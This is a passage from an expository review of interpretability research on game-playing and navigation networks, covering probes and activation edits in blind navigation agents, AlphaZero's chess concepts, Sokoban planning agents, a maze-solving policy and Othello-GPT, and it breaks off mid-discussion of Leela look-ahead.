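When the screen is full of clues, it is hard to tell whether an agent is using memory or perception. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using agents with no camera or collision sensor. The agents had to reach a given point, such as 5 meters north and 2 meters west, in simulated copies of real buildings. Each agent received the position of the goal and its own position and heading relative to the start. Its only memory was a three-layer LSTM.

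These agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in buildings they had never entered. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means taking the shortest path every time and a failure counts as zero. A hand-written rule that moves an agent toward the goal and along any wall it hits scored 46% on the same measure, even though the researchers specified which way to turn at each wall.

A linear probe on the LSTM identified with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision, and a probe using only ten of the 3,072 values in the LSTM's memory reached 96%. The agents had learned to infer collisions from moves that carried them a shorter distance than expected.

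To find out how far back the memory reaches, the researchers let the LSTM process only the most recent observations. With just the latest one, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 meters on average. The agents had not trained with shortened memories, which may explain some of the drop in performance. But agents trained with a memory of 256 steps, the longest the team could manage, also did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

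To test what those steps contribute, the team copied the LSTM state of an agent that had reached its goal into a second agent back at the starting point. The second agent had trained in other buildings to navigate with a transplanted memory. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, about 22 percentage points higher than the first agent's. It was also 13 points higher than that of second agents that started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network led along the same path, which is the fairer comparison.

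The second agent cut out the first agent's detours and, when the first agent's route had been inefficient, also crossed floor that the first had never visited. The memory was equally useful for the trip back from the goal to the start. A stored list of moves would not easily explain either result. But the second agent had learned to use the memory this way, so the transplant doesn't prove that the first agent used the same information to choose its route.

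The researchers then trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking the walkable area within 2.5 meters of the agent's path. The average overlap with the true plan (IoU) was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the untrained network's memory. The drawing network was large and nonlinear, and it had learned what buildings usually look like, so when an agent had followed one wall, the plan often included a parallel wall to complete the corridor. Wijmans and colleagues therefore describe the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for such predictions.

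The hidden state also kept less of what no longer mattered, as in the T-Maze with irrelevant variables. A decoder could estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of about 1 meter, compared with 3.2 meters when it received the memory of an unrelated trip. Its errors were larger for positions on detours that the agent had since abandoned.

The evidence for maps is weaker in agents that can see. When the researchers repeated the floor-plan test with agents that had a depth camera, the untrained network's memory scored slightly higher on overlap (42.9% to 40.1%), while the trained network's scored higher on accuracy averaged over walkable and blocked areas (61.8% to 53.1%). An agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it, and the researchers suggest that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. Sighted agents might also store something sparser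 than a floor plan, such as which rooms connect.

### Grid-like units and the dispute about them

The blind agents received their position at every step. An animal in the dark has to work it out by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. Rats have nerve cells called grid cells, each of which becomes active at many places in a room, and these places form a regular pattern of triangles. Such a repeating code can be efficient. If one group of cells repeats every 3 meters along a line and another every 4 meters, then at 7 meters the first group is 1 meter into its cycle and the second is 3 meters into its own. That combination occurs only once in 12 meters. The network updates the code by adding each movement to the position in both cycles.

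In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained an LSTM to track its position from its own movement, and reported grid-like units in the layer that received the LSTM's output. They then built a navigation agent on top of this network. The grid-like units attracted attention because nobody had programmed the pattern in. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei had found related patterns in recurrent networks at about the same time, but the grids in their networks were often square instead of triangular, according to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory. The review also describes a concern that Banino's units are no more grid-like than low-pass filtered noise. Blurring a random image produces blobs at fairly even distances, so such an image can score fairly well on a measure of regularity.

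Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete raised a broader objection in 2022. They trained large numbers of networks with different settings, and most of the networks that learned to track position had no grid-like units. Grids appeared only with particular design choices, especially in the signals that the networks learned to predict. These signals imitate place cells, nerve cells that become active around one location. If the grids come from the choice of signal, they are weak evidence of what path integration requires.

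Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had raised the concern about filtered noise, defended the general approach. They replied that triangular grids appear reliably, and only, when their mathematical theory predicts them, such as when the target signal has a ring of inhibition around its center. According to the review, training for an efficient code of position can produce triangular grids by itself, but their axes point in different directions, and requiring path integration lines them up.

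Both sides hold that the grids depend on the training target, but they disagree about whether that target is a reasonable model of the brain. Many networks track position without grids, and this result matters more for understanding how networks track position. A network can also have grid-like units but track position with other units. Mikkel Lepperød's group reported in 2023 that "toroidal cells", and not the grid cells, were responsible for path integration in its virtual agents.

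### Can extra training targets bring out hidden cards?

If the training target shapes what a network stores, designers might choose targets that encourage it to represent hidden information. Recurrent world models such as Dreamer do this by learning to predict what comes next. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) tried a lighter method on Skyjo, a card game in which each player starts with 12 cards, most of them face down, and tries to finish with a low total.

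SkyNet builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans by searching ahead in a learned model of a game. It adds two training targets, who will win and how the players will rank. It also adds "ego conditioning", which specifies the player whose viewpoint the network uses to evaluate the position. After 1,000 rounds of training, SkyNet won 75.3% of 1,000 games against an ordinary MuZero with the same amount of training.

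Haile then trained linear probes on activations from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. Using SkyNet's ego-conditioned activations, the probes predicted the total value of a player's own face-down cards with an R² of 0.076 and the opponent's with an R² of 0.168. Both scores were negative for the ordinary MuZero and for SkyNet's activations before ego conditioning. Haile concludes that the extra targets help the network retain traces of hidden information.

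The evidence for this is thin. Nobody has looked at the face-down cards, so the best clue to their total is how many there are. A Skyjo card is worth about 5 points on average, so ten of them should total about 51 and two about 10. Probes decoded the number of face-down cards from all three sets of activations with an R² of at least 0.75, so a well-fitted probe should have predicted the total better than a constant guess in every case. The negative scores for the total may reflect a problem with the probes more than missing information. Haile did not report a probe on the raw input, which might have scored higher than all of them.

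The design also can't separate the effect of the new targets from that of ego conditioning, because Haile did not retrain the network with only one of the two. The positive scores appeared only after ego conditioning was added, and it may have helped just by identifying whose cards were whose. The full SkyNet won 81.1% of games against a version with ego conditioning switched off after training. But a network trained with an input may play badly without it for reasons unrelated to hidden cards.

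SkyNet computes its representation from the cards now on the table and a list of the last 16 public actions, much as DQN computes its own from four frames, so it isn't a clear case of memory either. Anything a player did before those 16 actions can influence its estimate only through its effect on the cards on the table.

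## What do board-game networks compute from layer to layer?

Chess, unlike Skyjo, has no hidden cards, and chess networks usually receive the board as symbols instead of a picture. The input to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, is a stack of 8×8 grids called planes. One plane has a 1 on every square where the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Eleven more do the same for the player's other types of piece and for each of the opponent's. The network therefore doesn't have to find or remember the pieces. Studying its layers can show how a network gets from a known state to abstract properties, such as king safety, but not how it recovers state from pixels.

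### AlphaZero's chess network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a version with 119 input planes. Each of the last eight positions takes up 14 planes, 12 for the pieces and 2 for repetitions, and another 7 hold the side to move, castling rights and move counters. The network then has 20 blocks, each with an output of 8×8×256, or 16,384 activations. Every square keeps its own 256 numbers at every depth. As in ResNet-50, a typical block adds a correction to its input:

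$$z^l = \max\big(0,\; z^{l-1} + g^l(z^{l-1})\big)$$

where *g* contains two 3×3 convolutions. After the last block, the network splits into two outputs. One gives a probability for each move, and the other, the value, predicts the result of the game.

During play, AlphaZero combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices and its value toward the game results. All games are self-play, so the network never learns from human moves or labels. McGrath and colleagues examined the network without the search.

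### A bishop's diagonal, one square at a time

A bishop can move any distance along an open diagonal, so from a1, the bottom left corner, it can attack h8, the top right corner, seven squares away. A 3×3 convolution carries information only one square in any direction, so a piece on h8 can't affect the activations at a1 until the seventh convolution. At two convolutions per block, this takes between three and four blocks.

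A small hand-built network shows how the calculation could work. Let *B* be 1 on the bishop's square and *O* be 1 on every square with another piece. *R*ₖ marks the squares that the bishop attacks within *k* steps toward the upper right. If *s*′ is the square diagonally below and to the left of *s*, then

$$R_k(s) = \max\big(0,\; B(s') + R_{k-1}(s') - O(s')\big), \qquad R_0 = 0$$

With the bishop on a1, the first step marks b2, the second adds c3, and the seventh adds h8. If a pawn is on e5, the fourth step still marks e5, because the bishop attacks the pawn. But the fifth step gives f6 a value of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the diagonal ends at the pawn. The calculation needs *B* and *O* at every step, and a network that adds corrections to its input can easily keep them.

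Some facts about the diagonal could be available in earlier layers. A unit on d4 is three squares from a1 and four from h8, so after four convolutions it could detect that a bishop in one corner attacks a queen in the other. But AlphaZero's output assigns each move to the square where it starts, so the information must still reach the bishop's square.

McGrath and colleagues found signs of a similar calculation in the trained network. They used non-negative matrix factorization, the method Hilton and colleagues had applied to CoinRun, to split each block's activations into 36 factors. One factor in the first layer marked diagonal moves toward the upper right, but only up to three squares long. Longer moves appeared in later layers. A reach of three squares takes three convolutions, and a block contains only two. The third is probably the separate convolution that comes before the first block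 in AlphaZero's original design. A factor in layer 3 seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. The researchers interpreted these factors by looking at sample positions, and they could not explain most factors in later layers.

### Probing for chess concepts

For a more systematic test, McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for properties such as king safety, threats and mobility (roughly, how many squares the pieces attack). They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

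The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and separate ones to test it. For every concept *c*, every layer and many stages of training, they looked for the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\Big)$$

The second term pushes most of the 16,384 weights to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns. Probes for yes-or-no concepts also convert the weighted sum into a probability. Their score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 85% scores 0.70.

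McGrath and colleagues plot the results for each concept as a surface, which they call a what-when-where plot. One axis is the layer, the other is the number of training steps, and the height is the probe's score. Two edges of the surface serve as controls, because layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is the untrained network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, reports a third control that replaced the concept with random numbers and scored zero everywhere. Since no layer can add information, a score that rises with depth means the concept has become easier to decode.

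### When and where the concepts appear

Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of who is ahead, was hard to decode before 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onward, probes predicted it with an R² above 0.75 after 10 layers. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

AlphaZero's play improved during the same period, and the network from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reviewed games between different stages before he saw the probe results. He thought the earlier network had only a crude understanding of material, meaning the value of the pieces on the board, while the later one understood it well. He attributed the next improvement, up to step 64,000, mainly to king safety. McGrath and colleagues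 also predicted AlphaZero's value output from several Stockfish terms, and material became important before king safety, threats and mobility did. These results agree well in timing, but they don't show that the decodable concepts caused the better play.

Most scores rose quickly across the layers and leveled off by about block 10. The later blocks may be selecting moves or computing properties that weren't on the list. One exception was the mate threat, where the opponent could checkmate immediately if it were their turn. This property became more decodable throughout the network. Detecting it requires working out the consequences of a move that nobody has played, so the network encodes at least a little look-ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) investigates look-ahead in another chess program.

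By contrast, Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance (a comparison of the types of pieces each side has) were easiest to decode in an early layer of well-trained networks, and the probes did much worse in later layers. The network may use this information and then discard it, or start encoding it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Imbalance contributed almost nothing when the researchers predicted the value output, which fits the first explanation. Either way, a study of only the last layer, like DeepMind's map of DQN, could miss properties that matter in earlier layers.

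Many of the concepts that never became decodable involved pawns. For example, probes did poorly at counting a player's pawns on squares of the same color as that player's bishop. But this may be partly due to the penalty on the probes' weights, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe has to cover many squares.

The results for material support this suspicion. Probes could decode each player's material at every layer, even from the raw input, but they could decode the difference between the two only after training. Without the penalty, a probe could decode the difference wherever both players' material was decodable, by subtracting the weights for Black's material from the weights for White's. The low scores must therefore come from the penalty's limit on how many weights the probe can use, so a low score in this study is weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

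### Positions where the queen can be taken

Even the probe for Stockfish's total score made some large errors. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of positions where its predictions from block 10 of the fully trained network were worst. The probe scored White higher than Stockfish's formula did in 12 of these positions, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

Stockfish and AlphaZero handle exchanges of pieces differently. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's, and White can recapture on the next move. If a queen is worth nine pawns, White is nine pawns behind on the board, but the position will be about even after the recapture. Stockfish's formula can largely ignore the pending recapture because the engine searches further during an exchange and applies the formula afterward. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network's evaluation has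 to account for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probe picked up information about such recaptures from the activations, even though they had trained it to predict Stockfish's score.

This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that the researchers examined, so they did not select it for its striking result. But the explanation rests on 12 positions, and nobody changed the activations to see whether AlphaZero's evaluation changed too. The explanation is also difficult to test by changing the position, because this can change a second concept at the same time. For example, if the queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check.

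### Do Hex and Go networks follow the same order?

In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed an AlphaZero-style agent that plays on a 9×9 board. They tested nine concepts, including the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

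For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards and compared them with boards that had the relevant pieces placed at random. As a control, they applied the same rearrangement of cells to every board before giving it to the network. This keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex.

Probes decoded short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. A bridge, for example, was short-term if it was already connected to the sides, so that using it would win the game, and long-term if it was useful only later. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need more information from across the board, or may be closer to the choice of a move. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes partly detect that someone is about to win, since boards with a short-term concept contain an almost complete chain.

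The agent's first layer receives all 81 cells at once and has no built-in information about which ones are neighbors, so the argument about the bishop's diagonal doesn't apply. The agent had to learn the board's layout. By the 15th of 20 training checkpoints, the cells with the most similar first-layer weights were nearly always neighbors on the board.

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use the concepts, giving it 100 boards per concept on which only the right replies would win. Its play started to improve before the probe scores did. This suggests that the search finds a useful pattern first, and the network learns it later by imitating the search. By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces. But in 25% of the dead-cell tests, it still played in a dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it. An agent that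 is already winning may still win after such a move, so this doesn't necessarily show that it fails to recognize dead cells.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) probed two Go networks, one trained on human games and the other through self-play, for two kinds of concept. The first kind was patterns that simple rules can identify, such as walls, which are lines of stones of the same color. Probes decoded these best in early layers, with average AUCs of 0.96 and 0.98 for the two networks. The second kind was terms that reviewers used in comments on 9,524 games. Probes predicted these best in later layers, with average AUCs of only 0.68 and 0.70.

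The low scores may partly reflect how reviewers comment on games, not just what the networks encode. Reviewers often leave out obvious patterns and mention things that never happened in the game, so the probes had to predict what a person would write as well as what was on the board. They predicted terms for clear patterns much better. For "pincer", a kind of attack near a corner, the AUC was 0.91 in both networks. Go terms were also easier to predict than ordinary words, and probes on the network trained on human games did better than probes on an untrained copy.

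### Chess networks without convolutions

Newer chess networks can move information across the board in fewer layers. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, now uses a transformer. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a version with 15 layers and about 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares like a word in a sentence. Attention can connect a1 to h8 in a single layer, so the network doesn't need the several layers that convolutions would take to link the two ends of a long bishop move.

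Human concepts may still be easier to decode in early layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), probe accuracy for well-defined concepts was about 80% to 85% in layers 2 to 5 of a chess network, then fell steadily up to layer 15. The paper describes this as a change from human-like to "alien" thinking, but the decline may have the same causes as the late drop in the scores for threats in AlphaZero.

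*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) converts the input and each of Leela's 15 layers into a choice of move, then has the 16 resulting players compete and solve chess puzzles. This method doesn't require choosing human concepts to look for. It measures how useful a layer's information already is for playing, which a probe for king safety or threats can't do.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

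Probes for known concepts can't reveal what else the later layers encode. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have.

They first compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. For each set, they calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations cover.

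| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 (move output) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games covered about 5% more directions in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, although their input had a slightly lower rank. The researchers took this as a sign that these layers might contain new concepts. This is only a rough sign, because an extra direction may not correspond to anything a chess player would call a concept.

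To find candidates, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones that it had also considered. They looked for a vector *v* with as little total weight as possible that satisfied

$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad\text{for all } t \le T$$

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations *t* moves into the preferred and the worse continuation. The vector represents something that the preferred plan increases. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

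The next two tests removed most of the candidates. In the first, an earlier version of AlphaZero trained on example positions for a concept, and the researchers checked whether it then chose the right moves in new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second test kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than directions from human games, and it removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

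Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
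| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight.

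Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so it can't rule out that the grandmasters learned to look for surprising moves in general rather than these particular concepts. The researchers think this is less likely for players who already look for such moves routinely.

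## Does the network use the state that a probe finds?

Most of what researchers know about AlphaZero's concepts comes from decoding them. With several other game-playing networks, researchers have also changed an encoded variable and watched how the network then played. The most thorough example is an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and it helps to work out a route before moving.

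### Decoding a plan square by square

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) agent, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC agents are model-free, meaning they have no built-in component for simulating the game, unlike MuZero. Researchers suspected that DRC agents plan anyway, because they solve more levels when given extra computing time before their first move.

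A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose gates use convolutions, so its cell state is a stack of grids instead of a single vector. The agent has three ConvLSTM layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Its input, like AlphaZero's, is a stack of symbolic grids.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent two properties of every square:

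- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Researchers find the correct value by watching how the agent plays the rest of the level, because the current board doesn't determine it. A successful probe therefore decodes what the agent is going to do, not a hidden part of the board.

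The main probes receive only the 32 numbers at one square, so they need 5 × 32 = 160 weights. Such a small, local probe can't work out a route by itself. The researchers scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five values, because "never" is the right answer for so many squares. The probes on the cell state scored far higher than control probes on the raw input, and their scores were similar in all three layers. Using a 3×3 patch of squares as input improved the controls considerably but hardly helped the cell-state probes. This suggests that the agent stores the plan for each square at that square's own position in the grid.

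When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. To see how these paths develop, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later moves better. They interpret this as the plan improving, but the score measures whether the agent follows the plan, so a bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it. However, extra time also helps the agent solve levels, and this benefit appeared reliably during training only once probes could decode the two properties well.

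### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, the researchers added a probe's weights for a chosen value to the cell state at chosen squares. They designed 25 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 where it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each kind.

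Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route at the place where the routes split. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with five sets of random directions of similar size. The table shows average success rates and standard deviations in percent.

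| Edited layer | Longer walk, probe | Longer walk, random | Longer box route, probe | Longer box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

Random directions succeeded surprisingly often, probably because each level has only two routes and the edit changes squares on the short one at every step. Any disturbance that makes those squares look bad leaves the agent with the long route. The gap between the probe and random columns therefore shows how much the choice of direction matters. It is largest for boxes in layer 3, at about 77 percentage points. In layer 1 it is only about 25 points, so much of the success there may come from any disturbance to the short route.

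Success rates can't be negative, so an average of 27.8 with a standard deviation of 37.9 means that the five random trials gave very uneven results. Rates of 0, 0, 0, 50 and 90, for example, would give about the same figures. Some random directions may have worked nearly as well as the probe's, while others did almost nothing. This is plausible with only 32 dimensions, where a random vector typically has about 18% of its length along any given direction and is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. Five random sets are too few to estimate the average precisely, but the five trained probes all gave nearly the same result.

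The experiment shows that the agent uses these representations, at least in levels designed to offer a clear choice. It doesn't show how the agent builds a plan.

### From probes to channels and kernels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the mechanism in another DRC agent. It also has three layers and three ticks, but it receives a color image and was trained on 10×10 boards. The researchers inspected all 96 channels, the grids that make up the hidden state, instead of training probes. They classed 59 as path channels. A typical path channel represents one direction and is active at the squares from which a box or the agent will later move that way. Of the other 37, some contain the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 had no pattern the researchers could identify.

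To test this classification, they set a group of channels to zero before each step and let the network recompute them from the current image. This removes what the channels had stored but leaves their short-term calculations intact. Zeroing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while zeroing the others reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, but zeroing just 37 of them, chosen at random, still reduced the share by 41.3%.

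The researchers then edited the channels to make the agent choose a different next move, and compared the results with edits based on probes.

| What the edit changed | Success with channels | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent movement | 53.2% ± 2.1 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for agent movement support this, but for box movement the difference is about as large as the uncertainty, so the probes evidently found most of what matters there.

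Whether a network uses a variable can depend on the situation. This may explain why Taufeeque and colleagues found low scores for agent movement, while Bush and colleagues' edits to the walking route succeeded at least 90% of the time. The agent-movement channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues did not exclude moves that push a box, and Bush and colleagues tested the walking route in levels where the agent first has to walk to the boxes.

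Because the channels correspond to directions of movement, the researchers could also read the planning procedure from the convolutional weights. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is on square 7, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. In a simplified version of the mechanism, filters that detect boxes and targets activate the "push right" channel at squares 1 and 6. One kernel then extends the activation a square to the right, and another extends it a square to the left. After one application, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active, and after two, the whole path is active. Extending the path only from the box would take five applications. Other kernels pass the activation to a channel for a different direction, which lets a path turn a corner.

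Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels spread these values back along the path, which weakens its last few steps and lets an alternative path emerge. If two paths for a box remain, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between two such channels, both paths stayed active.

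The agent's preference for short routes also comes from this process. The agent loses a little reward with each step, but the path channels don't seem to encode a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They also got it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they had trained separately. The explanation is partial because many channels have no label, but it shows much more than that a plan can be decoded.

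### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

Changing a few channels can also redirect an agent that solves mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a convolutional network with 3.5 million weights, trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

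About halfway through, the network has 128 channels with 16×16 activations each. Mini and colleagues picked out 11 that were most active at the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

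The 40% understates the effect, because two cheese positions can call for the same move. The 11% from the control shows that the channels also have a weaker effect on the agent through something other than the cheese's position.

In a simpler test, Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they calculated the probability of each move along the direct path to a target square and took the geometric mean:

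$$\bar p = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

A path with two moves of probability 0.9 and 0.4 has a score of √0.36 = 0.6. Over all squares in 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also encode the cheese's position outside those channels. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. The agent tends to go to that corner, which weakens the effect of even a successful edit to the cheese's position.

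### A board reconstructed from moves

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on 20 million lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Its task was to predict which moves could legally come next. It received no pictures of the game and no information about the board or the rules.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced this network and reported that nonlinear probes could decode from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work if the squares are instead labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, the probe accuracies in *Linear Latent World Models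 in Simple Transformers* (2023) rise from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth.

The labels matter because color is an XOR of ownership and turn. A disc is black if it belongs to the opponent or it is black's turn, but not both. If the network encodes ownership and turn along separate directions, only a nonlinear probe can combine them into a color. The first linear probes therefore failed because of the labels chosen for them, even though the network did have a linear code for the board.

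Adding the direction for "yours" at a square that holds one of the player's own discs makes the network predict the moves that would be legal if the disc were the opponent's. However, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that the network uses the encoded board only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

Two studies from 2026 look more closely at how the network organizes these directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced the separate directions for every combination of square and content with a probe that has one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each kind of content. The score for content *c* at square *s* is

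$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

where *B* is a matrix computed linearly from the activations. With 52 numbers per square and two per kind of content, this probe was also about 99% accurate. It needs 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

Most of that reduction isn't specific to Othello. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the three scores for a square, so two directions per square are enough, for a total of 65,536 weights. The rest of the reduction is only modest evidence that different squares share some structure.

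Lee and colleagues edited the encoded board with both kinds of probe. They counted as errors every illegal move the network predicted and every legal move it missed, and found almost none, even when they changed several squares at once. These results look slightly better than they should, because they tried a range of edit strengths for each example. Still, it is hard to explain how the edits could produce the right set of moves for so many altered boards if the network didn't use the encoded board to predict them.

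In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the encoded board in these variants almost as well as a probe trained on the variant itself. The network therefore seems to share one representation of the board between games with different rules.

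In a further variant, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules the same but scrambled the names of the squares. The probes' directions for the two games were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03 (1 would mean identical). After the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. They then applied a single rotation to the activations for a game with ordinary names, and at every layer but the last, this made the network predict the right moves under the scrambled names.

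### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela receives the current chess position as input, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests whether its network represents future moves. The study uses the network without its search program and counts each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's next move after the opponent's reply.

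Erik Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching on about 22,500 puzzles. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker version of the network, which favored changes that matter for reasons a simple rule of thumb would miss. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

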